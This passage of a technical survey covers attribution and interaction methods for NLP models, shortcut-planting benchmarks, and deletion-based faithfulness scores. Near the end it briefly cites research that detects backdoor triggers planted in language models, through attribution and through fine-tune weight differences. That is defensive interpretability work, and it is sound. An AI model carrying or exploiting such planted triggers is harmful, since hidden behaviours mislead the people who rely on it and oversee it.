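To check the assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until R² passed 0.9. For each of the largest terms, they removed one word at a time from its set and counted how often the smaller set was also among the largest terms. Suppose the four largest terms are those for the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three each score 1, and the last scores 1/2 because {1} is among the largest terms but {3} isn't. The rate is the average of these scores, 7/8.

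The measured rate was always above 80%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single-word term counts fully as long as the empty set is on the list. If four fifths of the terms are for single words, the rate is at least 80% regardless of the pairs. A second measure was the share of sets that could be built up one word at a time with every stage on the list. It was close to 100%, which is better evidence that the larger sets follow the pattern too.

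Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with an additive model on film reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and image captions. They used 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n model calls, where n is the number of features. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 features, and about 4,100 to 36,900 for the film reviews, which had 256 to 512 words. ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than the additive model on average, and it kept improving with more calls after the additive model had stopped. On reviews and captions, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. It was only three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

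For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters but the appendix lists one with 3 billion, so it is unclear which produced the results. The appendix also gives the average interaction of any set T over all contexts as −2F(T). The factor should be (−2)^|T|, as in *SPEX*, which equals −2 only for a single word and is +4 for a pair.

### When the hierarchy assumption fails

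A pure XOR rule violates the assumption, because its pair term is large and its single-word terms are zero. Splitting on either word alone doesn't improve a tree's predictions, so the tree would pick one of the two from 500 words only by chance. Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem when trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten random five-word terms and none of their subsets.

ProxySPEX can still find some interaction shortcuts, even though their words separately carry little or no information about the label, because it analyzes v on one input rather than the pattern in the dataset. For the pair of code words from the previous section, v was 1 with both words in place and 1/3 otherwise. The single-word Fourier terms are then −1/6 each and the pair term is 1/6. All three are equal in magnitude, so the trees can find the pair.

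Double negatives are harder to find. If the text is positive with "never fails", negative with either word alone and positive with neither, then v follows an XOR rule. In practice, the two words probably don't have exactly equal effects on their own, so the trees can still find a useful first split. For a suspected rule of this form, SPEX is the safer choice because it can find a pair without first finding the individual words. Testing the pair directly is even simpler.

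### Later methods and outside comparisons

Any surrogate's interactions may also differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP fits trees, but it then estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them as a correction. It also uses a new formula that makes extracting interactions from deep trees faster than in ProxySPEX, where the number of steps can grow as 4ᵈ with the depth d.

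The correction doesn't always help. Its random error grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹/m for interactions among k features, where n is the total number of features and m is the number of calls. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when m is far larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples in a 1,000-word text, the second condition would require far more than a million calls. They report lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method across 54 datasets, but the benchmark is their own.

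Independent tests are scarce. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ProxySPEX with an additive method on parts of a model instead of words. Both methods were used to find the attention heads (small components of each layer) that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. The additive method did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. But ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments, and ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads here while the additive method searched all 1,024. The result suggests that measuring interactions isn't always worth the extra evaluations, but it doesn't show how well ProxySPEX works on text.

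*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared single-token explanations with two kinds of interaction explanation, using BERT and BART on NLI and fact-checking. It built each kind with three attribution methods. The choice of method significantly affected most of the properties it measured, and no method was consistently best. The quality of an interaction explanation can therefore depend on the attribution scores used to build it.

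### Interaction methods on known grammars

R² measures how well a surrogate predicts a model's outputs, but not whether a method finds the words that the model combines. To test this, Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks on artificial languages with known rules. Each network learned to distinguish well-formed strings from strings with one symbol changed, and reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. The researchers reasoned that a network can be perfect only if it has learned the rule.

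In the first language, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. In the second, called Dyck-2, two types of brackets had to be properly nested, so "([])" was allowed and "([)]" was not. For each symbol with a true partner, its interactions with all the other symbols were ranked. A score of 1 means the true partner always came first, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

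They tested several methods and several baselines for the removed symbols. The table shows some of the results. "Removing both" is the drop in output from removing both symbols of a pair. The Shapley-Taylor index is a variant of the SII. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice to score pairs.

| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: from well-formed strings | Identical symbols: from corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: samples that fit the rest |
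|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| SII | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

The baseline mattered at least as much as the method. No method in the table reliably found the right pairs with a baseline of zeros, a common default. The SII and the Shapley-Taylor index were perfect or nearly so with the best baseline for each language. For the brackets, that baseline replaced each opening or closing bracket with its counterpart of the other type. This changes every symbol while keeping the string well-formed, but ordinary text has no obvious equivalent. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining symbols worked almost as well and is easier to imitate in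 ordinary text, for example with a language model that fills in blanks.

Archipelago and integrated Hessians were less dependable at recovering the rules, but each had a perfect score on the first language with one of the baselines, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that they consistently fail is too strong. Removing both symbols gave good results, although its score mixes the pair's interaction with the symbols' separate effects. A method can therefore do well on this test by ranking the right pair first without measuring the interaction correctly.

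They then applied the methods to RoBERTa after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked how highly each method ranked a word's interaction with its grammatical parent, such as the noun an adjective modifies. The best score, 0.76, came from replacing both words with padding tokens. Replacing them with random words scored about 0.5. The SII scored highest with a baseline of zeros (0.75), which had given its worst results on the artificial languages.

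Nobody knows which word pairs RoBERTa combines, so a low score here could mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't follow the parse tree. Still, the reversal for zeros is a reason not to assume that a baseline chosen on a toy task will suit a language model. The tests also covered only pairs, and the artificial strings had at most 20 symbols, so they don't show whether SPEX or ProxySPEX finds the right words in a long document.

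### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on the number of features and on whether there is already a suspect:

| Situation | Method | Calls per input |
|---|---|---|
| One suspected pair | run all four versions | 4 for each baseline |
| Up to 14 features | run every mask and calculate the terms exactly | at most 16,384 |
| 15 to about 60 features | fit all terms up to pairs, or triples if affordable | a few thousand or more |
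| Hundreds of features | ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n |
| Hundreds of features, XOR-like rule suspected | SPEX | about 30,000 to 40,000 |

The second row follows from the number of calls SPEX makes. At its standard setting, it makes 21,504 calls for 12 to 36 features, more than the total number of masks for 14 features. For somewhat longer inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest fitting the small Fourier terms directly, which they observe usually predicts outputs better than Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap.

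Using sentences instead of words as features greatly reduces the number of features and makes the masked text less strange, but it can't show which words inside a sentence matter. A practical compromise is to find the important sentences first and then analyse only their words, leaving the rest of the text in place. This would miss a combination of words only if a sentence containing one of them seemed unimportant in the first step.

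Reports of interactions should include the surrogate's R² on new masks, whatever the method. On the longer DROP paragraphs, SPEX explained only about half of the variance in most length groups, so its list may have missed important interactions. A low R² can result from too few calls to the model or from model behaviour that isn't sparse. In the second case, SPEX can fail outright.

Sparsity appears to be common in large language models. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, most interactions are negligible when the model doesn't rely on very large groups of words and its output responds monotonically to masking. The paper finds this pattern in models such as Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the vast majority of interactions are close to zero.

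These results only partly support SPEX. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* measured AND and OR terms, not Fourier terms, and a single AND term for ten words becomes 1,024 Fourier terms. A small share of the possible terms can also be a large number. One percent is about 10 terms for 10 words, but more than 10,000 for 20 words.

A correct list of terms can still be hard to use. Most people won't read two hundred terms for one review, and many of those terms may express a single rule. For example, if a model responds to any one of five synonyms, expressing that OR rule takes 31 Möbius terms with alternating signs. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both name readability as a limitation. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026), whose co-author Yu also worked on SPEX and ProxySPEX, proposes five levels of evidence for interpretation methods and includes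 SPEX among those that struggle to reach some of them.

Two practices from their positive example, a method for finding interactions between genes, could make such lists more useful. The method repeats the analysis on resampled data and keeps only the interactions that recur. In one study, biologists also assessed the results without knowing which were top-ranked and which were mid-ranked or random. Someone looking for artifacts could do the same with word pairs. A pair that recurs across many reviews is a better candidate than one that is strong in a single review, and mixing in random pairs shows how easily a reader can invent an explanation for any two words. The remaining candidates are few enough to test by editing the text.

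## Testing attribution methods on shortcuts planted in the training data

When a model is trained on a real dataset, nobody knows exactly which words it relies on, so there is no correct answer to compare an attribution with. Researchers can instead plant a rule in the training data, check that the model has learned it, and see whether the attribution highlights the words in the rule. Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods in a similar way, using artificial grammars, but a planted shortcut can be added to ordinary text.

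### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues describe a protocol with six steps:

1. Choose a rule that the attribution method ought to reveal.
2. Copy randomly chosen examples from a real dataset, insert the rule's tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the rule. Add enough of these synthetic examples to make the training set 20% larger, and make a separate test set that contains nothing else.
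3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the first model uses the rule.
5. Run each attribution method on the synthetic test set and rank the tokens in every example by score.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

They tried three rules with invented tokens that don't occur in the original data. In the table, P, N and X stand for these tokens.

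| Rule | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | P | N |
| Token in context | P and X | N and X |
| Ordered pair | P before N | N before P |

For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also added decoys. They inserted one of the rule's tokens on its own into some of the ordinary examples and left the labels unchanged, so that the synthetic examples would look less unusual to the model. The decoys also make these rules depend on both tokens. Without decoys, P would appear only with X, and a model could ignore X and still get every example right.

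Step 4 has two checks. The model trained on the mixed data should get nearly all of the synthetic test examples right, and Bastings and colleagues measured about 99.9% accuracy on average. The model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same examples, and it got 50%. The second check shows that the rest of the text doesn't predict the label, so the first model must be using the planted tokens.

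These checks don't show that the model relies on *both* tokens of a two-token rule. Every synthetic test example contains both, so a model that ignored X would pass too. A third check could use examples with only one of the tokens, where the planted rule should no longer determine the prediction.

### Precision and mean rank

*Precision at k* is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the planted rule, averaged over the test examples. Here k is the number of tokens in the rule, so it is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. *Mean rank* is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. (The paper's formula for the rank has a set difference the wrong way round, but its definition in words is clear.)

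If an attribution method ranks P first and X seventeenth in a review, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 17. A precision near 0.5 on a two-token rule often means that the method found one token and missed the other. It could also mean that it found both tokens in half of the examples and neither in the rest, so it helps to look at the rank as well.

### Results for BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues planted the rules in three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST2), much longer film reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The table shows the range of precision across the three datasets. *Gradient norm* scores a token by the length (L2 norm) of its gradient vector. The LIME scores are from 3,000 masked copies of each input.

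| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient norm | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
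| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | BERT | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | LSTM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

No method was best on both models. The gradient norm nearly always ranked both planted tokens at the top for BERT, with a mean rank of 2 on every two-token dataset. For the LSTM, it usually put only one there. On SST2 with the ordered pair, its mean rank for the LSTM was 15, compared with 17 for a random ranking, so the other token ranked about as low as it would by chance.

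A faithful method would score 0.5 if the LSTM ignored one of the tokens, but the LSTM probably used both tokens of the ordered pair. On IMDB, LIME had a precision of 0.80 for the same LSTM, so it must have ranked both tokens at the top in at least 60% of the reviews. LIME computes its scores by masking words, so both tokens must have affected the output in most reviews.

A method that finds single-token shortcuts won't necessarily find shortcuts that depend on a pair of tokens. With the LSTM, gradient times input had perfect precision on all three single-token datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 expected from a random ranking. This method can give negative scores, so a token that strongly affects the output can end up at the bottom of the ranking if its score is negative.

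Precision also depended on how each method was configured. For BERT and the single token on IMDB, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. For LIME, the number of masked copies mattered on long inputs. With BERT and the ordered pair on IMDB, its precision was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000.

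How a token's gradient components were combined into one score had an even larger effect. Taking their mean instead of the vector's length reduced precision on BERT from at least 0.87 to between 0.34 and 0.46. This is probably because BERT subtracts the mean from each token's vector before processing it further, so adding the same amount to every component doesn't change the output. The gradient components with respect to the raw vector must therefore sum to zero, and their mean is zero apart from rounding error. Bastings and colleagues blame the use of the mean for an earlier result by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

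All of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not mean much. The invented tokens are also an unusually clear signal, because they have no other meaning and determine the label in all the synthetic examples, which make up a sixth of the training data. The words in "3 out of 10", by contrast, appear in many reviews where they aren't a rating. A method may therefore succeed on the invented tokens and still fail on real artifacts. One that fails even on the invented tokens is a poor choice for finding real artifacts in a similar model.

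### Finding the tokens without finding the rule

The BERT results show that an attribution with one score per word can locate an interaction shortcut. Neither token in a two-token rule predicts the label on its own, but the gradient norm ranked both above every other word in nearly all the examples. Someone who looked at a few of these examples would know which words to test.

However, as with the AND and OR rules for two words, the scores don't show how the tokens are related. In the ordered-pair shortcut, "P before N" and "N before P" lead to opposite labels, but a perfect attribution highlights the same two tokens in both cases. The gradient norm is never negative, so it also doesn't show which label a token favours.

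A pairwise interaction score would show that P and N work together, but not that their order matters, because it only compares inputs in which the tokens are present or masked. Testing for order requires swapping them. To use precision at k, the tester must also know how many tokens the rule has, but someone reading the highlights doesn't know whether to stop after two words or five.

### Reassigning every label

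In the protocol above, most training examples keep their original text and label. Zhou and colleagues instead change the whole dataset so that a model can't do well without the planted feature. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then edit the input to match the new label. With r = 0.5, the original text carries no information about the label, so any model that clearly beats chance must be using the edits. On a small test set, a model can score above chance by luck; one that guesses on 100 examples will get at least 60 right about 3% of the time.

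They applied this to 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. In reviews labeled positive, they changed every "a" and "an" to "the", and in reviews labeled negative, they changed every "an" and "the" to "a". An LSTM then reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles.

The LSTM had an *attention* layer, which gives each position in the text a weight, and people sometimes read these weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but got only 10.3% of the attention, on average over 11 training runs, so the weights were nearly useless for finding this shortcut. They could still reflect the computation accurately, because an LSTM's internal state at one word also contains information about the words around it, and the model could have picked up "the" from its state at the next word.

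In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. In one run, nearly all of the attention went to the useful articles, but this pattern didn't recur in ten further runs.

Zhou and colleagues also tested *rationale models*, which select some of the words in a text and then classify it from those words alone. In the simple version, all but one of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they sometimes selected articles from the irrelevant half. The classifier doesn't have to use every selected word, so a selected word may have had no effect on the prediction.

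Gradients, LIME and SHAP were tested only on pictures of birds, so the results don't transfer directly to text. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside the altered region, which covered 40% of the picture on average. The methods were better at detecting a watermark than at detecting the absence of one.

Missing features are an even harder problem in text. If every positive review contains the word P and no negative review does, a model can predict "negative" because P is missing, which leaves no word to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an attribution as correct if it falls anywhere an edit *could* have been made. Before explaining a real model, they recommend training similar models that are certain to use known features and checking that the chosen method highlights those features.

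### Shortcuts that aren't a few words

Lexical overlap has no particular location in the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that even a successful attribution would highlight all the tokens of a HANS example, so a reader couldn't tell that overlap was the reason for the prediction.

Their alternative, *training-feature attribution*, looks at the training data. It first finds the training examples that most influenced a given prediction. One version picks the examples whose internal representations are most similar to that of the test input. Another uses gradients to estimate how the prediction would change if an example had counted for more in training. The method then highlights the tokens that make these examples influential. Most training hypotheses contain some words that aren't in the premise, so highlights that fall only on shared words suggest that the prediction relied on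 overlap.

They trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI examples and explained its errors on HANS, where it had answered "entailment" incorrectly. They counted how often the top training token appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis:

| Method of choosing training examples | Top token appears in both sentences |
|---|---|
| Similarity | 72% and 81% |
| Gradients | 38% and 40% |
| Random | 17% |

Each row gives two figures, one for each way of scoring the tokens. Similarity may do better partly because of which examples it selects. HANS inputs have complete overlap, so the most similar training examples probably have a lot of it too, and then almost any highlighted token will appear in both sentences. The 81% therefore doesn't show that the highlights identified the pattern, though retrieving such examples is still useful because a person who reads several may notice what they have in common.

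Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used the influential examples to find a previously unreported pattern in the question-answering dataset BoolQ. For test questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training questions often had the same form. Rewording the test questions as "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but BERT changed only 23% of them. Rewording them as "Is X and Y the same?" should reverse none, but BERT changed 10%. BERT was therefore responding to the questions' form in a way that didn't match their meaning.

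This approach works best with test examples on which the shortcut leads to mistakes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for such examples the biggest caveat. HANS contains them for the overlap shortcut, but only because McCoy and colleagues already suspected that models used it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The tests so far measure only whether the right words get high scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied whether people who see the scores recognise the shortcut, using nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning. The researchers planted neutral adjectives, first names or gendered pronouns in IMDB reviews and trained a model on them. The students knew that some words were correlated with the labels, but not which ones. Each student did three tasks, each with a different explanation and kind of planted word. In each task, they saw ten reviews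 that the model had misclassified and could test the model on new text.

| What the students saw | Planted words identified |
|---|---|
| Influential training reviews, without highlights | 3.7% |
| The misclassified review, with highlights from integrated gradients | 31.6% |
| Influential training reviews, with highlights | 47.0% |

Nine students are too few for precise estimates, but even with the best explanation they found fewer than half of the planted words. The shortcuts were based on individual words, and the students knew what kind of pattern to look for. A shortcut based on a combination of words would probably be harder to recognise.

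A larger study with images tested people who had no warning of the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time.

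They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
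| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of concepts named in advance) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to clearly reject the spurious model. SmoothGrad had some effect, with a median rating of 3 for the spurious model and 4 for the normal one. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people more sceptical in general. Only TCAV brought the median below 3, and only for participants who had been warned.

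Adebayo and colleagues also found many false alarms. On hand X-rays with a hospital tag, they compared each attribution with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Integrated gradients scored 0.67 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.46 for a model that didn't. Plain gradients scored 0.65 and 0.56. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

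Precision and mean rank don't measure false alarms. An invented token might get a high score because it is unusual, even in a model that has learned nothing about it. Bastings and colleagues' protocol includes a model trained without the rule, so a tester can compute the same attributions on that model and see whether the invented tokens still rank highest.

Someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut may not look at any input that contains it. If a pair of words occurs in 1% of the examples, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no example with the pair, and attributions can't highlight words that aren't in the input. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected signal and computing explanations for the class that goes with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may nevertheless be able to detect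 unsuspected shortcuts.

### Tests on newer language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a weaker and more natural shortcut than invented tokens. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews, and planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training examples. The model's accuracy on the test reviews depended strongly on the name:

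| Review | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

When 1% of the training examples contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. A shortcut can therefore have a large effect even when it appears in far less of the data than the one-sixth that Bastings and colleagues used.

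Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attributions could distinguish the planted name from a random one in the same positive reviews, since a method might give high scores to any name. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. A new method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, but its own developers made the comparison. The method selects the attention heads that push most strongly towards a label and traces their contributions back to the tokens. When the researchers switched off such heads, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of about 30, so much of the shortcut did depend on them.

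In the rating "4/10", the new method gave "10" a higher score than "4". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can combine the two numbers only once it reaches the second. A high score on the last word of a phrase may therefore reflect the whole phrase. Eshuijs and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which a model combines the information in a sentence at the full stop, which makes the full stop look like the most important token.

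Researchers seem to have run few tests of this kind on current large language models. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients singled out a planted word in such a model, but marked only a region of the text when the planted rule depended on the input's length. Researchers more often evaluate attributions for these models by deleting parts of the input, without knowing in advance which words the model uses, as in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026).

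*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) comes closer to testing attributions against a known correct result. Its test prompts contain two passages, only the second of which answers the question, and two other language models mark the tokens needed for the answer. This establishes where the answer is in the prompt, but the model under test might still have answered from memory or from a cue in the question. An attribution that pointed to the marked tokens would then be plausible but not faithful.

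Planted data can also test methods that trace predictions to training examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes large language models on invented facts, so only the documents that state a fact can be its source. Existing methods got worse at finding these documents when more of them repeated the same fact, and when other documents used wording similar to the question. This could make shortcuts harder to find, because the pattern behind a shortcut usually appears in many training examples.

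*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for a planted word without needing an input that contains it. It measures how much fine-tuning changed a model's processing of each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The raw scores were misleading because mostly the same tokens stood out in every fine-tuned version of the same base model. Even in two unrelated versions without a planted word, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method could find the planted word only by comparing each token's score with the same token's scores in several clean versions. Since it examines one token at a time, it may be less suited to finding a pair of ordinary words that matter only together.

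## Scoring explanations by deleting words when words interact

If a model was already trained on ordinary data, researchers have no planted shortcut to use as a known answer, so they usually delete words in order of their attribution scores and measure how the output changes. If the top-ranked words matter most, deleting them first should lower the output quickly. The test requires only a model, a text and a ranking.

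### Two deletion scores

The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) is the average drop in output over a series of deletions:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words)], summed over i from 1 to N

N is the number of words, f(x) is the output for the full text (usually the probability of the predicted class), and "first" refers to the order of deletion. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines two common scores. *Comprehensiveness* is the AOPC for deleting from the highest-ranked word down, and higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the AOPC for deleting from the lowest-ranked word up, and lower is better, because the output should not fall much while the top-ranked words remain.

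Other papers use fewer steps. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) delete the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words to measure comprehensiveness, and keep only those words to measure sufficiency. Two papers can therefore report different comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores for the same ranking.

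### Four small models

Edin and colleagues show how much these scores depend on the model, using four models small enough to check by hand. Each takes four words and outputs 1 when all of them are present. Two are linear:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

In a linear model, the coefficients are the correct attributions, so the correct order of deletion is known:

| Model and score | Order of deletion | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Average |
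|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, comprehensiveness | x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.75 |
| f₁, sufficiency | x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 0.50 |
| f₂, comprehensiveness | x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| f₂, sufficiency | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃ | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 0.35 |

Both rankings are perfectly correct, but f₂ gets the better result on both scores because it relies mostly on one word.

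The other two models combine words in pairs:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

These have no coefficients for single words, so Edin and colleagues searched all 24 orders for the best possible scores. Several orders tie for each, and the table shows one of them:

| Model and score | Order of deletion | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
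| f₃ (or), best comprehensiveness | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 0.600 |
| f₃ (or), best sufficiency | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1 | 0.325 |
| f₄ (and), best comprehensiveness | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.925 |
| f₄ (and), best sufficiency | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.650 |

With "or", the first deletion never has any effect, while with "and", two deletions can bring the output to zero.

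The best possible sufficiency is the lowest AOPC that any order can get, which is also the worst possible comprehensiveness. For f₄ this is 0.65, higher than the best possible comprehensiveness for f₃. Someone who compared the two models by comprehensiveness would therefore prefer the worst explanation of f₄ to the best explanation of f₃.

### When a correct ranking scores like a random one

In a linear model, reversing the order with the best comprehensiveness gives the order with the best sufficiency. In f₃ and f₄, no single ranking is best on both scores. The Shapley values, for example, are 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄ in both models, since they don't distinguish AND from OR. Ranking the words by these values gives the following results:

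| | Shapley ranking | Average of all orders | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₃ (or), comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| f₃ (or), sufficiency | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.325 |
| f₄ (and), comprehensiveness | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.925 |
| f₄ (and), sufficiency | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The Shapley ranking puts the two more important words first in both models, but its sufficiency for f₃ and its comprehensiveness for f₄ are barely better than a random ranking's.

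Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, attribute such conflicts to the different claims that the scores test. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the selected words, while sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to support it. A third criterion, *infidelity*, tests how accurately the attributions predict the size of the change caused by a random edit, using the average squared difference between predicted and actual changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

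They conclude that the choice of criterion should depend on what someone uses the explanation to claim, and that it is a mistake to look for one correct measure. That seems right for artifacts. Comprehensiveness is the relevant score for showing that a prediction depends on a suspicious word, while sufficiency is needed to claim that the highlighted words account for the prediction by themselves.

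Criteria that compare the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the changes also work poorly when words interact. Edin and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two words is present. When both are present, deleting either one changes nothing, so each score would have to be 0, but deleting both changes the output by 1, so the scores would also have to add up to 1. Sarpong and Commey also list a simpler check, whether the scores add up to the total change in output. Integrated gradients and other complete methods pass it trivially, so it can't show which of them is better.

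### Normalising the scores

To make models comparable, Edin and colleagues rescale each AOPC by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could give for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

(This formula comes from the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead, which would give values between −1 and 0.) For both linear models, the correct ranking now gets a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

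The exact version finds the limits by trying every order of deletion. Edin and colleagues say this takes N! runs of the model for a text of N words, which is about 479 million runs for 12 words. But many orders produce the same shortened texts, so a program that stores the outputs needs only 2ᴺ runs, or 4,096 for 12 words. Both numbers grow too quickly for the exact version to be practical on long texts.

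The approximate version uses *beam search*. It tries deleting each word, keeps the B most promising orders, extends each by one more deletion, and repeats until no words are left. It does this once for each limit, which takes about B × N² runs in total. With B = 5, a text of 100 words needs about 50,000 runs, which take around a minute with BERT on a powerful graphics card. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

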